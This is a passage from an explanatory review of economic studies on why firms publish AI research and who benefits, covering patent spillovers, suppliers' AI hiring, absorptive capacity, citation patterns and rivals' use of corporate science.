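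A public method also needs a lot of work before it makes money. Jee and Sohn point out that engineers have to adapt a general algorithm to a particular product, and a firm can patent what they learn or keep it secret. So the firm can publish the algorithm and still own much of what makes it valuable. It can also build on its own old research. *How to grow new applications out of old research?*, a 2026 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, reports that firms sharply increased investments that built on past deep-learning research (machine learning with many-layered neural networks).

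Hartmann claims more cautiously in a thesis that data explain only part of the increase in corporate AI research. He adds that whether data give a company an advantage depends on what it sells.

Yue (2024), in *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation*, accepts that owning the complement explains openness in a wide range of industries, but says that it fails to explain recent developments in AI. The history of the transformer partly supports him. OpenAI trained its early GPT models largely on text from the public web, so it did not need private data like Google's search logs. For language models, the scarce assets were chips, money and people who knew how to train very large networks, and a well-funded start-up could get all three. Hartmann and Henkel were writing about a period when many of the commercial uses of machine learning were in advertising, speech and images,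 where the large companies' private data were harder to replace.

### Who patents the follow-on work

If firms gain from the work that others build on their papers, some of that gain should appear in their patents. Jee and Sohn looked for it using 56,981 papers that ten leading AI conferences and ten journals published between 2006 and 2016. Of these, 5,835 had at least one author from one of 86 listed companies that had sponsored at least one of the conferences. Microsoft published 1,811 of the company papers, Google 838 and IBM 809, so well over half came from three firms.

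For each company paper, Jee and Sohn collected the follow-on papers from the same conferences and journals. They call these the paper's knowledge spillover pool. They searched a worldwide database for patents up to 2017 that cited anything in the pool, and noted whether the publishing firm was among the applicants.

Suppose Microsoft publishes a speech-recognition method in 2010, and a university team publishes an improved version in 2012 that cites it. In 2014, Microsoft and a phone maker each apply for a patent that cites the university paper. Jee and Sohn would count one patent event for the publishing firm and one for outsiders, even though neither patent cites Microsoft's paper.

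They counted 146 of these events for publishing firms and 5,533 for everyone else, so publishing firms account for less than 3 percent of the total. (The article once gives the larger number as 5,333, but only 5,533 fits its count of records.) The same patent can count more than once. If it cites a follow-on paper that builds on four company papers, it counts four times.

That share makes the publisher look worse than it should, since the comparison sets one firm against every other company, university and inventor in the world. Jee and Sohn were more interested in what happens as the pool grows. They used a Cox model, a method that the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972 and that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates how quickly the next patent arrives:

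patenting rate = baseline rate × exp(b₁ × number of follow-on papers + b₂ × similarity + b₃ × company share + other factors)

The baseline rate can vary over time in any pattern, so the method requires no assumption about how fast patents normally appear. Each coefficient b measures how strongly one characteristic raises or lowers the rate, and the publisher and the outsiders have separate values of b₁, b₂ and b₃. The other factors include the paper's age, the authors' publication record, the firm's size, the number of patents the firm applied for that year and how often earlier patents had cited the pool. Jee and Sohn measured the pool one year before each patent application.

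The coefficient on the number of follow-on papers is 0.0228 for the publisher and 0.0068 for outsiders. For ten more follow-on papers, that gives:

- Publisher: exp(10 × 0.0228) = exp(0.228) ≈ 1.26, or about 26 percent more patenting.
- Outsiders: exp(10 × 0.0068) = exp(0.068) ≈ 1.07, or about 7 percent more patenting.

The gap between the two coefficients is far too large to be due to chance. The publisher's gain is larger in percentage terms, but outsiders gain roughly ten times as many patents. For the publisher, 26 percent of 146 is about 38 patents, while for outsiders, 7 percent of 5,533 is about 390. These totals are illustrative, not causal estimates, because Jee and Sohn observed which papers had more followers and did not give any paper extra ones.

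The model also implies that the publisher's patenting rate almost never catches up with that of all outsiders combined. If a company paper's pool is average in other respects, and its publisher and the outsiders have patented equally often so far, the paper would need about 170 follow-on papers for the two rates to match. The average in the data was 11 and the maximum was 301.

Jee and Sohn tested two other characteristics of the pool. They used the papers' keywords to score how closely the follow-on papers resembled the original in subject, from 0 to 1, and they measured the share of follow-on papers with a company author. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

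| Change in the follow-on papers | Publisher's patenting | Outsiders' patenting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more papers | +26% | +7% |
| Similarity higher by 0.1 | +26% | +11% |
| Company share higher by 10 percentage points | +2% (not significant) | +2% (weakly significant) |

The publisher does relatively well when other researchers stay close to its original problem. That makes sense if the firm chose the problem because it mattered to its products. The publisher has no such advantage when other companies write the follow-on papers. Jee and Sohn advise firms to consider who is likely to build on a paper before publishing it, and to be wary of a topic that attracts mostly companies unless the publishing firm owns something those companies lack.

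These results could have other explanations. A very good paper will attract more followers and also lead to more patents, and Jee and Sohn acknowledge that they could not measure a paper's quality directly. Quality alone would not obviously favour the publisher over outsiders, but a firm's long-term commitment to a subject might. Suppose Microsoft decides to spend ten years on speech recognition. Its researchers will write many papers, cite their own earlier ones and apply for patents. Jee and Sohn describe no step that removes a firm's own later papers from the pool, so some of the knowledge that appears to come back from outside may never have left the firm.

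The count also misses patents that cite only the original paper, which is where a firm's most direct use of its own research would appear. A patent can cite a paper because it casts doubt on the invention's novelty, rather than because the invention built on it. About 19 percent of the patents' citations to follow-on papers were of this type.

The study's biggest gap on the question of who gains most is that it doesn't break down the 5,533 events by type of patent owner. Microsoft might lose customers because of a patent that belongs to Google, but not because of one that belongs to a hospital-equipment maker. The study therefore can't show whether a publisher is earning a modest return while helping firms that don't compete with it, or is helping its competitors. Its data also end in 2017, the year the transformer paper was published.

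### Suppliers that learn from their customers' papers

A publishing firm can also benefit without patenting anything, if its suppliers become better at machine learning. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) argue in *Publishing to Coordinate* that this is one reason companies publish AI research.

A carmaker might want smarter cameras from its supplier. To make them, the supplier would have to hire machine-learning engineers and design a system around that carmaker's cars. If the carmaker later abandons the project, the supplier has wasted its money. Even if the project continues, the carmaker can demand a lower price once the supplier has spent the money, which economists call a hold-up problem. A contract offers limited protection because neither side knows what the technology will look like in three years. The supplier may therefore decide not to invest, which leaves both companies worse off.

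Jiao and colleagues think that research papers make this less likely because they teach suppliers how the customer's methods work and give public evidence that the customer is serious about AI. Each supplier knows that the others can see the papers too, which wouldn't be true of private letters. This matters if the smart camera is useful only when another supplier also delivers a smart braking system.

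To test the idea, Jiao and colleagues assembled data on listed American companies from 2014 to 2019, covering 43,137 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). They used a commercial database to identify each company's suppliers, customers, business partners and competitors, and online employment profiles to count the people with AI skills at each of those firms. They then asked whether a company that published more AI papers in one year had suppliers with more AI staff in the next.

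An increase of one standard deviation in a company's AI papers was associated with 7.1 percent more AI staff at suppliers. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Because of how the study scales its paper counts, that increase equals about nine extra papers for a company that already publishes twenty a year.

The effect on staff is also small in absolute terms. Suppliers have an average of 13.5 AI employees, so the 7.1 percent increase is about one extra person. Jiao and colleagues also report an average of 50, but that number appears to be on the scale they used for the statistics, not a count of people.

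The analysis includes firm fixed effects, so it compares each company with itself in other years. Lasting differences between companies, such as better management or better suppliers, therefore can't produce the result. Year fixed effects remove changes that affected all firms at once, such as the general excitement about AI in 2018. The 7.1 percent figure also accounts for how many AI staff the suppliers already had.

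Jiao and colleagues found no significant link between a company's AI papers and the AI staff of its customers, partners or competitors. They take this as a sign that companies choose to publish research that helps suppliers and hold back research that would help competitors. The estimate for competitors is almost exactly zero. The evidence on partners is less clear. Their estimate is half as large as the one for suppliers, but it is so imprecise that the true effects on the two groups could be equal.

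The result for patents needs the same caution, because the data don't show that patents have no effect. When Jiao and colleagues included AI papers and AI patents in one analysis, only papers had a significant link to suppliers' staff. That would fit the idea that patents discourage suppliers by making them ask for permission. But the estimate for patents was more than 60 percent of the estimate for papers, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

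If suppliers' hiring solves a coordination problem, the link should be stronger where coordination is harder. It was stronger in industries with newer supplier relationships, longer supply chains and suppliers from more varied industries. These differences were only borderline significant, though, and the difference between industries with many and few suppliers could easily be due to chance.

Jiao and colleagues tested whether a company's papers are linked to its own sales the following year. They used a mediation analysis, which tries to split an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here the suppliers' AI staff, and the part that doesn't. Companies whose suppliers had more AI staff went on to sell more. Once the analysis included suppliers' staff, the remaining link between papers and sales was not significant. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the benefit reaches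 the publisher entirely through its suppliers.

Their estimates don't support that. The part that passes through suppliers is only 7.1 percent of the estimated total (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The other 93 percent is the direct link, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also don't report how papers relate to sales when suppliers are left out, so it isn't clear that there was a reliable effect to explain. At best, the analysis shows that a small return through suppliers is plausible.

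They found some support for this view in the stock market. Companies with more AI papers relative to their assets had higher share returns in the following year, after allowing for size, past returns, profitability and research spending. Investors may have been slow to recognise the value of the research. But the controls don't include industry, and AI papers come disproportionately from technology companies, whose shares did very well over much of that period for many reasons.

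Jiao and colleagues had no natural experiment, meaning an event unrelated to suppliers that made some companies publish more, so a common cause could explain their main result. A carmaker that decides to develop driver-assistance systems will probably publish more AI research and also ask its suppliers for smarter components. The suppliers would then hire AI staff to fill the orders, and might never read the papers. Fixed effects don't remove this problem, because the carmaker's decision is a change within one company over time. Measuring the suppliers a year later doesn't remove it either, since hiring takes time. The evidence also comes from a small part of the sample, because only about 2 percent of the firm-years had any AI paper.

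Hiring is also an imperfect sign that a firm has used published research. A supplier can hire ten machine-learning engineers without using anything its customer has published, and a rival that already employs hundreds can use a new paper within weeks without hiring anyone. So the zero result for competitors' hiring doesn't mean that rivals got nothing from the papers. It is consistent with Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's finding that firms publish less when rivals use their research.

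## The view that only a few well-equipped firms can use it

Anyone can download a company's research paper, but using it requires people who understand the method, and often data and computing power as well. If only a handful of firms have all of these, open publication mostly moves knowledge from one large technology company to another. The number of firms that could read the transformer paper would then be a poor measure of how many benefited from it.

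### What the reader has to bring

A firm builds its absorptive capacity, or ability to use outside research, largely by doing its own research. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in 1989 that research spending both creates new knowledge and makes a firm better at taking in other people's. For example, an engineer who has trained neural networks for years can read a new paper in an afternoon and guess which parts will matter, while a firm without such an engineer may never hear of the paper.

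Copying a paper costs almost nothing, but getting its method to work can be expensive, and a small firm may have to spend about as much as a large one. Suppose a paper describes a way to cut the cost of training models by 20 percent, but any firm must first spend $300,000 on engineers' time to use it.

- A firm that spends $500 million a year on training saves $100 million.
- A firm that spends $1.5 million saves $300,000 and breaks even in the first year.
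- A firm that spends $100,000 saves $20,000 a year, so it will probably ignore the paper.

In this example, other large labs gain the most from a large lab's paper, and they are also the most likely to compete with it. When few firms are equipped to use the research, the total spillover is smaller, but a larger share of it goes to rivals.

A firm can also understand a paper and still lack the complementary assets to profit from it. For example, hiring two good engineers would not help a start-up that has no medical images to train a diagnostic system on.

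### Whether machine learning has raised the bar

Google's team trained its largest transformer on eight chips in 2017. In 2024, Meta published a long paper on its Llama 3 models, the largest of which was trained on up to 16,000 chips. Few readers could repeat that work to check it. Others could test Meta's ideas on small models, but a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. A firm without a big computing cluster therefore can't always tell which published ideas are worth adopting.

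Released code and models have also made the research usable by firms with fewer resources. When researchers release working code, other firms don't have to write it themselves. If code cut the $300,000 in the example to $10,000, a firm that spends only $50,000 a year on training would break even. A firm can also skip most of the training by starting from a released model and training it a little further on its own examples, sometimes on a single chip. Meta released the trained parameters of Llama 3 as well as the paper, so a maker of hospital software could adapt the model without repeating Meta's work.

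Firms probably now find it harder to build a leading model and easier to use one. Hardly anyone has measured how much unequal computing power affects the use of published research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe the largest technology companies' advantage in data, computing power and skilled staff, but they do not test how it affects other readers of the research.

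The best-known work on the "compute divide" is about who writes papers. In 2020, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ahmed and Wahed found large technology companies increasingly involved, particularly after deep learning took off in 2012. But a university or small firm that can't afford to produce such research may still be able to use it.

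### Three kinds of citation

Without direct measurements of whether other firms use corporate research, researchers study citations, and the answer depends on which documents they compare. A citation from one paper to another shows that the earlier research reached other researchers, who may have no product to sell. A citation from one patent to another shows some connection between two inventions, but neither has to be related to a published paper. A patent that cites a company's paper comes closest to showing that another firm used corporate science.

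The recent studies of unequal access don't count patents of that last kind. Some track papers with company authors or funding but don't separate the firms that read them from the universities. Others track firms or countries but leave out company papers. So their evidence on who uses corporate papers is indirect.

### European firms and their neighbours

The firm-level evidence people cite most readily for this view comes from Igna and Venturini's *The determinants of AI innovation across European firms*. They studied 409 firms that applied to the European Patent Office for AI patents between 1995 and 2016 to find out why some produced more of these patents than others.

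To measure possible spillovers, they added up the patents of all other applicants and divided each applicant's total by its distance from the firm in kilometres. A patent 10 kilometres away therefore counts ten times as much as one 100 kilometres away. They did this separately for AI patents and for patents in information and communication technology (ICT), the older field from which much of AI grew. Their main result has roughly this form:

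expected AI patents = (own AI patents)^0.66 × (nearby ICT patents)^0.074 × other factors

The other factors include the firm's own ICT patents and the size of its AI research teams. On these figures, a firm with 10 percent more ICT patents nearby produces about 0.7 percent more AI patents the next year, while one with 10 percent more AI patents of its own produces about 6.5 percent more. Nearby AI patents and patents from public research bodies or individual inventors made no clear difference.

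When Igna and Venturini removed the most prolific AI patenter from the sample, the exponent on nearby ICT patents fell from 0.074 to 0.030. When they removed the top ten firms, it fell to 0.019. Neither lower figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Igna and Venturini conclude that the spillovers reach only firms at the frontier.

A result that depends on one firm out of 409 is weak evidence. Without that firm, the estimate's margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.08, so the true effect for the other 408 firms could be as large as the original estimate. The sample also leaves out Siemens, which accounts for about a quarter of AI patents at the European Patent Office, because Igna and Venturini could not match its patents to its many subsidiaries.

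Another of their results points the opposite way. For the 128 firms that first applied for an AI patent in 2009 or later, the exponent on nearby ICT patents was 0.146, against 0.083 for all firms in the same years. The estimate for newcomers is also imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that they fail to benefit from spillovers.

Igna and Venturini also looked at firms' patents in high-speed computing, storage and data analysis, which are a rough measure of computing skill. Firms that owned more of these patents produced more AI patents over the whole period. From 2009 the estimated link was almost the same size but no longer statistically significant. These patents are a poor measure of access to computing power, because a firm can own patents on fast computers without having a large cluster, or rent a cluster without owning any patents. The study also had no measure of the data each firm held.

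The bigger difficulty is that a firm's distance from other patenting firms is weak evidence of whether it learns from them. A firm in Munich has many patenting neighbours, but it also has more engineers to hire and more customers for technical products. The data don't show that the firm read its neighbours' patents, and the calculation leaves out company papers.

### Who takes up ideas from Big Tech's papers

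If only large technology companies (Big Tech) could use one another's research, most citations to it might come from those same companies. Gnewuch and Ruas looked for this pattern in 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the acknowledgements to identify each paper's funders. The table covers papers from 2018 to 2022.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
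|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Papers with industry funding had nearly twice the median citations of papers with other funding. But industry-funded papers aren't the same as company papers. A university paper with a Google grant in its acknowledgments counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google employees that lists no funder probably falls into the last row. Funding type also explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and read it as 13.3 percent of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

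They describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it tends to cite other industry-funded research. The effect is small. The share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers was about 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups, and both of the other groups favoured their own papers more strongly.

Even strong insularity would be weak evidence for the view, because it concerns which work industry-funded papers cite, not who reads those papers. By 2021, AI papers as a whole were citing industry-funded work more often than its share of papers would predict, so the wider field was reading it.

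Citing a paper is not the same as taking up its idea, and Giziński and colleagues tried to measure the second. They collected 166,455 AI papers with data up to 2020 and treated short phrases in the abstracts, such as "deep learning", as ideas that can pass from one paper to the next. For each phrase they calculated what they call a sticking factor:

sticking factor = papers that use the phrase and cite a paper that used it ÷ all papers that cite a paper that used it

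If 100 papers cite work that mentions "transfer learning" and 30 of them also mention the term, the factor is 0.30. Giziński and colleagues calculated the factor separately for cited papers from universities, from any of 17 large technology companies, and written by both together.

Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference, averaged over all phrases, in how readily phrases spread from university and Big Tech papers. But the two groups write about different things, and when the researchers compared the same phrase in both, it spread more readily from Big Tech papers. The gap was especially noticeable for phrases about data. The researchers suggest this reflects the companies' resources.

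Almost 98 percent of the papers in this sample had only academic authors, so most of the authors who repeated a phrase from a Big Tech paper must have worked at universities. Ideas from the best-equipped companies therefore seem to reach researchers with far less equipment, which counts against the strongest version of the view, at least for research. This doesn't show that a small firm could turn the same ideas into a product.

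An obvious weakness of the measure is that a text can repeat a phrase without using the idea behind it. Of the 251 highest-scoring phrases, 50 fell into a leftover category that included "paper" and "results". A research group can also mention a very large model in an abstract because it couldn't afford to train one.

Collaboration may matter more than either group's own resources. Papers with both Big Tech and academic authors were the most likely to be cited by other papers in the sample. About 54 percent of them had no such citations, compared with 61 percent of papers by Big Tech alone and 65 percent of purely academic ones. University partners can use the company's computers and data, unlike people who only read the finished paper.

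### Which patents build on which

Patent evidence is closer to business. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) identified 876,668 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones between 2010 and 2023. They examined whether firms' patents cite universities or other firms.

Fang and colleagues divided each group's share of the citations by its share of the patents, because a plain count of citations would mostly reflect how many patents each group owns. They then scaled the results to add up to 1. With two groups, a score of 0.5 for each means that a firm cites the average university patent as often as the average company patent.

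American firms scored 0.475 for universities and other research institutions and 0.525 for firms, which is close to neutral. The scores measure citations relative to patent ownership, not shares of citations. If universities owned 5 percent of the patents, a score of 0.475 would mean that they received about 4.5 percent of firms' citations.

American universities had very different scores, 0.898 for other research institutions and 0.102 for firms. Company patents cite university patents at almost the neutral rate, though university patents seldom cite company ones. These figures from Fang and colleagues don't really fit their description of an "ivory tower" in which firms make little direct use of university patents.

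In China, where they divided patent owners into three groups, private firms scored as follows:

| Owner of the cited patent | Score for private firms' AI patents | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| State-owned firms | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Universities and research institutions | 0.212 | 0.333 |

Chinese private firms favour other private firms' patents and cite university patents less than they would if they had no preference. Fang and colleagues conclude that private firms build more on the state sector than on one another because the last two scores add up to 0.533, but two of the three groups would together score 0.667 if firms had no preference.

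None of these scores separates large firms from small ones, so they can't show whether a few companies get most of the benefit. Fang and colleagues show that the top 1 percent of American patent owners held just over half of new AI patents in the mid-2010s. That fits the view, but a firm that owns no AI patents may still use other people's research.

The pattern of patent citations between countries also favours the well equipped. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) applies a gravity model to citations to AI patents from 2010 to 2023. Economists developed this model to explain trade, and it predicts that two countries will exchange more if they are larger and closer together.

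When Santarlasci and colleagues accounted for the size of each economy and its research spending, a country 10 percent further away received about 7 percent fewer citations. When they also accounted for each country's number of AI patents and how similar the two countries' AI specialities were, the difference fell to less than 1 percent. A country with 1 percent more AI patents gave or received about 0.7 percent more citations. Shared EU membership made no significant difference.

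The study concludes that technological capability matters more than geography or politics. That may be right, but part of the result arises because a country with more patents has more documents in which a citation can appear. If citations rose in proportion to patents, 1 percent more patents would go with 1 percent more citations, but the estimate is only 0.7 percent. So it doesn't show that the leading countries learn more per patent than the others. The study also treats each country as a unit, so one giant company that cites a great deal can raise its country's score.

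### Joint papers and private firms in China

Barabuffi and colleagues combined papers with patents to find out which regions of China benefit from research links. Using 176,441 AI papers from 2006 to 2020, they counted how often authors in each of 26 regions wrote with authors in the others. They then tested whether a region produced more AI patents when the regions its authors wrote with also produced more.

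When AI patents in a region's partner regions rose by 10 percent, its own rose by only about 0.5 percent on average. Regions that are already strong in AI tend to choose one another as partners, which could produce this result without any spillover. Barabuffi and colleagues tried to correct for this using the locations of elite universities founded before 1966, long before the current growth of AI.

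The effect depended heavily on who paid for a region's high-tech research:

spillover effect = 0.0741 + 0.1131 × ln(private firms' share of high-tech research spending)

At a private share of 90 percent, this gives 0.062, slightly more than the average effect. At 52 percent it gives zero. The shares of state-owned and foreign firms did not significantly change the spillover. Barabuffi and colleagues argue that private Chinese firms have a stronger incentive to search for outside research and turn it into patents, so links between regions may widen the gaps between them.

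The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. At the typical private share in the data, only about 27 percent, it gives an effect of −0.074, which is hard to reconcile with the positive average. The claim about widening gaps is also uncertain, because a higher private share went with fewer AI patents per person (a correlation of −0.70). If the regions with the most to gain were those behind, the links could narrow the gaps. But the correlation mixes differences between regions with changes over time, so it doesn't establish whether the links widen or narrow the gaps.

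The study is relevant to the use of corporate research mainly because it suggests that incentives matter as well as skill. Two regions can spend the same amount on research and have the same partners, yet get different results because different kinds of firm do the work. But Barabuffi and colleagues did not single out papers with company authors, and university researchers do most of China's AI research. The study therefore provides some evidence about who can use joint science, but very little about who uses Google's or Baidu's papers.

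### Whether weaker firms benefit later

People who expect wider benefits reply that the researchers in these studies looked too early and in the wrong place. A small bank might never read a paper on neural networks, but a software company could read it and sell the bank a better fraud detector five years later. The bank could use this without its own researchers or computing cluster. The link Jiao and colleagues found between companies' papers and their suppliers' AI hiring would fit the first step in this chain.

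The timing of the evidence lends this reply some support. Igna and Venturini's data end in 2016, before the transformer was introduced, and Giziński and colleagues' data end in 2020, before most firms could buy access to a capable language model. Newcomers in the European data also seem to have gained at least as much from nearby ICT patents as established firms did.

However, later adoption isn't automatic. Fang and colleagues found that the share of American AI patents from outside the ten areas that led in the late 1970s rose from 28 percent in 1981 to about 48 percent in 2010, then barely changed through 2023. In China, the equivalent share grew from 13 to 26 percent and was still rising. These figures measure where firms invent, so they don't count a bank that only buys the finished product.

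Open publication can help firms that could never use a paper themselves, provided that more than one well-equipped firm can. If a fraud detector based on published research saves a bank $1 million a year and the only supplier charges $900,000, the bank keeps $100,000 and most of the benefit goes to the supplier. If three suppliers have read the same paper and compete for the contract, the price might fall to $300,000 and the bank would keep $700,000.

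## The view that gains to rivals lead firms to publish less

Competition between suppliers is good for the bank but can be bad for the firm that published the research. If that firm is one of the three suppliers, it can charge only about $300,000 for a fraud detector that it might have sold for $900,000 if it had kept the method secret. Having paid for the research and then lowered its own price by publishing it, the firm may not publish its next useful finding, or it may cut its research budget.

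*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) provides the best evidence for this view. It links 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015 to the patents that cite them. Firms published more when their own patents used their science, and less when rivals' patents did. The model and estimates described here are from a March 2020 draft, and some figures may differ from the published ones.

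### A firm with one rival

Arora and colleagues start with two firms that sell in the same market. The first firm chooses how much research to do. Both firms then choose how much to invent, and finally they compete for customers. Research makes inventing cheaper for the firm that did it, but the rival can read the papers, so the rival's inventions get cheaper too. For a small increase in research, the effect on the first firm is:

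change in profit = saving on its own inventions − profit lost to the rival's extra inventions − cost of the research

Suppose a project costs $2 million and saves the firm $5 million in product development. If a rival's use of the results costs the firm $1 million in lost profit, the firm still gains $2 million, so it goes ahead with the project. If the rival gets better at using the results and the loss grows to $4 million, the firm would lose $1 million, so it drops the project. If a firm in an unrelated industry used the same results, the calculation would not change.

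In the model, a firm loses value when rivals use its research, but the effect on how much research it does is less certain. A rival that invents more may push the firm to invent more in response, and a firm with more inventions under way gets more out of its research. That could offset the loss, so data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

The firm in this model cannot keep its research secret, so it can reduce what its rival gains only by doing less research. AI labs can also choose secrecy, which matters when applying the results to them.

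### Measuring use by rivals

The sample is 3,807 listed American manufacturers, each with at least one patent and some spending on research and development (R&D). Arora and colleagues took the firms' papers from Web of Science, a catalogue of journals and conference proceedings, and looked for references to them on the front pages of patents. They spent much of their effort working out what each firm owned. About 30 percent of the firms changed their name at least once, and when one firm bought another, the researchers reassigned the acquired firm's patents to the buyer from that date.

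Internal use is the number of times a firm's patents cite its own papers. For rivals, Arora and colleagues didn't draw a line between competitors and everyone else. They gave each pair of firms a score from 0 to 1 for how much their sales overlap across industries, with extra weight on industries where a firm is a large seller. Then they calculated:

rival citations = sum over all other firms of (citations from that firm's patents × overlap score)

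If a chip maker's papers receive 10 citations from a firm with a score of 0.8 and 40 from a firm with a score of 0.05, the chip maker has (10 × 0.8) + (40 × 0.05) = 10 rival citations. The second firm cites the chip maker four times as often but contributes only 2 of the 10.

Among firms with at least one cited paper, the average firm's papers received 3.9 citations a year from its own patents and 8.6 from the patents of other firms in the sample. Weighting the outside citations by the citing firm's overlap with the publisher reduces the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the use by other firms probably did the publisher little harm.

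It would be hard for a firm to publish only papers that don't help its rivals, though, because papers that are useful inside the firm tend to be useful outside it. Papers cited by the firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms, compared with 0.1 for the rest. Most of the 800,000 papers had no visible connection to a patent, and the sample firms' patents cited only about 70,000 of them.

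### How strongly firms respond

Arora and colleagues then tested whether a year's citations predict how many papers the firm publishes two years later. Their main result has roughly this form:

ln(papers) = 0.069 × ln(internal citations) − 0.076 × ln(rival citations) + other factors

The other factors include the firm's accumulated R&D spending and patents, and firm and year fixed effects. On these figures, a firm publishes about 5 percent more papers when its internal citations double and about 5 percent fewer when its rival citations double. For a firm that publishes 20 papers a year, either change is about one paper.

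The positive link with internal use seems to come only from citations to papers less than about five years old, and from patents that other patents went on to cite heavily. Arora and colleagues infer that research managers have to show that recent work is useful to the company to keep their budgets. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017), in *Back to Basics*, had found the link with internal use in 4,736 firms from 1980 to 2006, before they added rivals to the analysis.

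Firms appear to respond to rivals slowly. Arora and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the previous five years. Rival citations from the year before made almost no difference, while those from four and five years before had the largest effect.

Share prices show a similar pattern. A firm's market value relative to its assets falls by about 2.5 percent when rival citations double and rises by about 1.7 percent when internal citations double. The estimate for rival citations is less secure for market value than for papers. It shrinks to between 56 and 72 percent of its original size when the analysis includes the research or patents of competing firms and of firms in similar technologies, and in one of the three versions of that analysis it is no longer clearly different from zero.

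### Do rivals cause the fall?

Cause and effect could run the other way, since a firm that publishes more gives its rivals more papers to cite. A promising new field can also increase both the firm's papers and its rivals' patents. Both problems would make papers and rival citations rise together, which would tend to hide a negative effect, but Arora and colleagues still found one. They also reduced both problems by using citations from at least two years earlier and by comparing each firm with itself over time.

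They addressed the second problem mainly with R&D tax credits, following a method that Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published in 2013. When a state raises its credit, research gets cheaper for a rival that works there, so the rival obtains more patents, some of which cite the publishing firm's papers. The tax change is unrelated to how promising the publisher's field is. Arora and colleagues predicted each rival's patents from its tax-adjusted cost of research, then used the predictions to isolate the part of rival citations that came from cheaper research. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable.

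The table compares the results with and without the tax credits. The percentages are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Change | Without tax credits | With tax credits |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, when internal citations double | +5% | +7% |
| Papers, when rival citations double | −5% | −10% |
| Market value, when internal citations double | +1.7% | +17% |
| Market value, when rival citations double | −2.5% | −25% |

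The estimates for papers are believable, with a margin of error for rivals that runs from about 6 to 13 percent fewer papers. The estimates for market value are harder to accept. They are about ten times as large as the estimates made without tax credits, and the margin of error for rivals runs from a loss of 1 percent to a loss of more than 40 percent.

Arora and colleagues also calculated that one more citation from an average rival lowers a firm's output by about 0.2 papers a year, and that about 0.6 of an internal citation offsets this drop. A firm can therefore tolerate considerable use by rivals as long as it keeps using the research itself.

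One serious doubt remains about the estimates that use tax credits. The credits lower a rival's research costs, which also strengthens the rival in ways unrelated to the publisher's papers. The rival may launch better products from its own ideas and take the publisher's customers. If the publisher then cuts its research because sales are down, the method will wrongly attribute the cut to the citations. Arora and colleagues account for rivals' research in some of their estimates, but not in the ones that use tax credits.

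A firm may also publish less because its field has matured. It may publish heavily while a technology is new and then turn to making products, just as rivals' patents begin to cite its early papers. The four-to-five-year delay would fit this explanation as well as it fits a gradual decision to stop helping competitors. The evidence from tax credits addresses this possibility better than it addresses the first doubt, but it doesn't make the estimate of internal use more reliable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate may be too high, and they don't claim that any of these relationships is causal.

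### How much of the decline rivals explain

American companies moved away from research over this period. Research fell from over 31 percent of the R&D that companies funded and performed in 1985 to about 20 percent in 2008, and stayed there. The sample firms published about 60 percent fewer papers relative to their sales, while their patents showed no clear trend. Xerox spun off its Palo Alto laboratory in 2002, after Apple, Microsoft and others had profited from ideas developed there, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016.

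Arora and colleagues think that firms publish less partly because rivals benefit from their research. Adjusted for the number of papers available, the average patent's citations to rivals' papers rose by about 350 percent between 1985 and 2015, and its citations to the firm's own papers rose by about 150 percent. In the draft, they combine these increases with the estimated effects and conclude that they could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate papers.

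That looks too high. The calculation multiplies 350 percent by 0.146, the tax-credit estimate for rivals, to get a fall of about 50 percent. But the estimate relates logarithms to logarithms, so that shortcut works only for small changes. A rise of 350 percent means 4.5 times as many citations:

- Rival citations: 4.5^(−0.146) ≈ 0.80, or 20 percent fewer papers.
- Internal citations: 2.5^0.083 ≈ 1.08, or 8 percent more papers.
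- Together: 0.80 × 1.08 ≈ 0.87, or about 13 percent fewer papers.

Against a fall of 60 percent relative to sales, that is roughly a fifth of the decline. (The draft uses 0.083 for internal citations here although its table of results gives 0.093, which barely changes the answer.)

The reason rivals' use grew faster is uncertain, but one suggestion is that knowledge now travels more quickly. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, pointed out that when Xerox began to sell copiers around 1950, it could patent a range of related techniques because hardly anyone else was working on them. When IBM researchers announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. Patent protection may also matter, since corporate research declined least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest.

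Machine learning looks much more like superconductivity than like copying. Anyone can read a new paper within days, and patents have done little to stop rivals from using the transformer. If the view is right, companies should have been especially reluctant to publish machine-learning research.

### The boom of the 2010s

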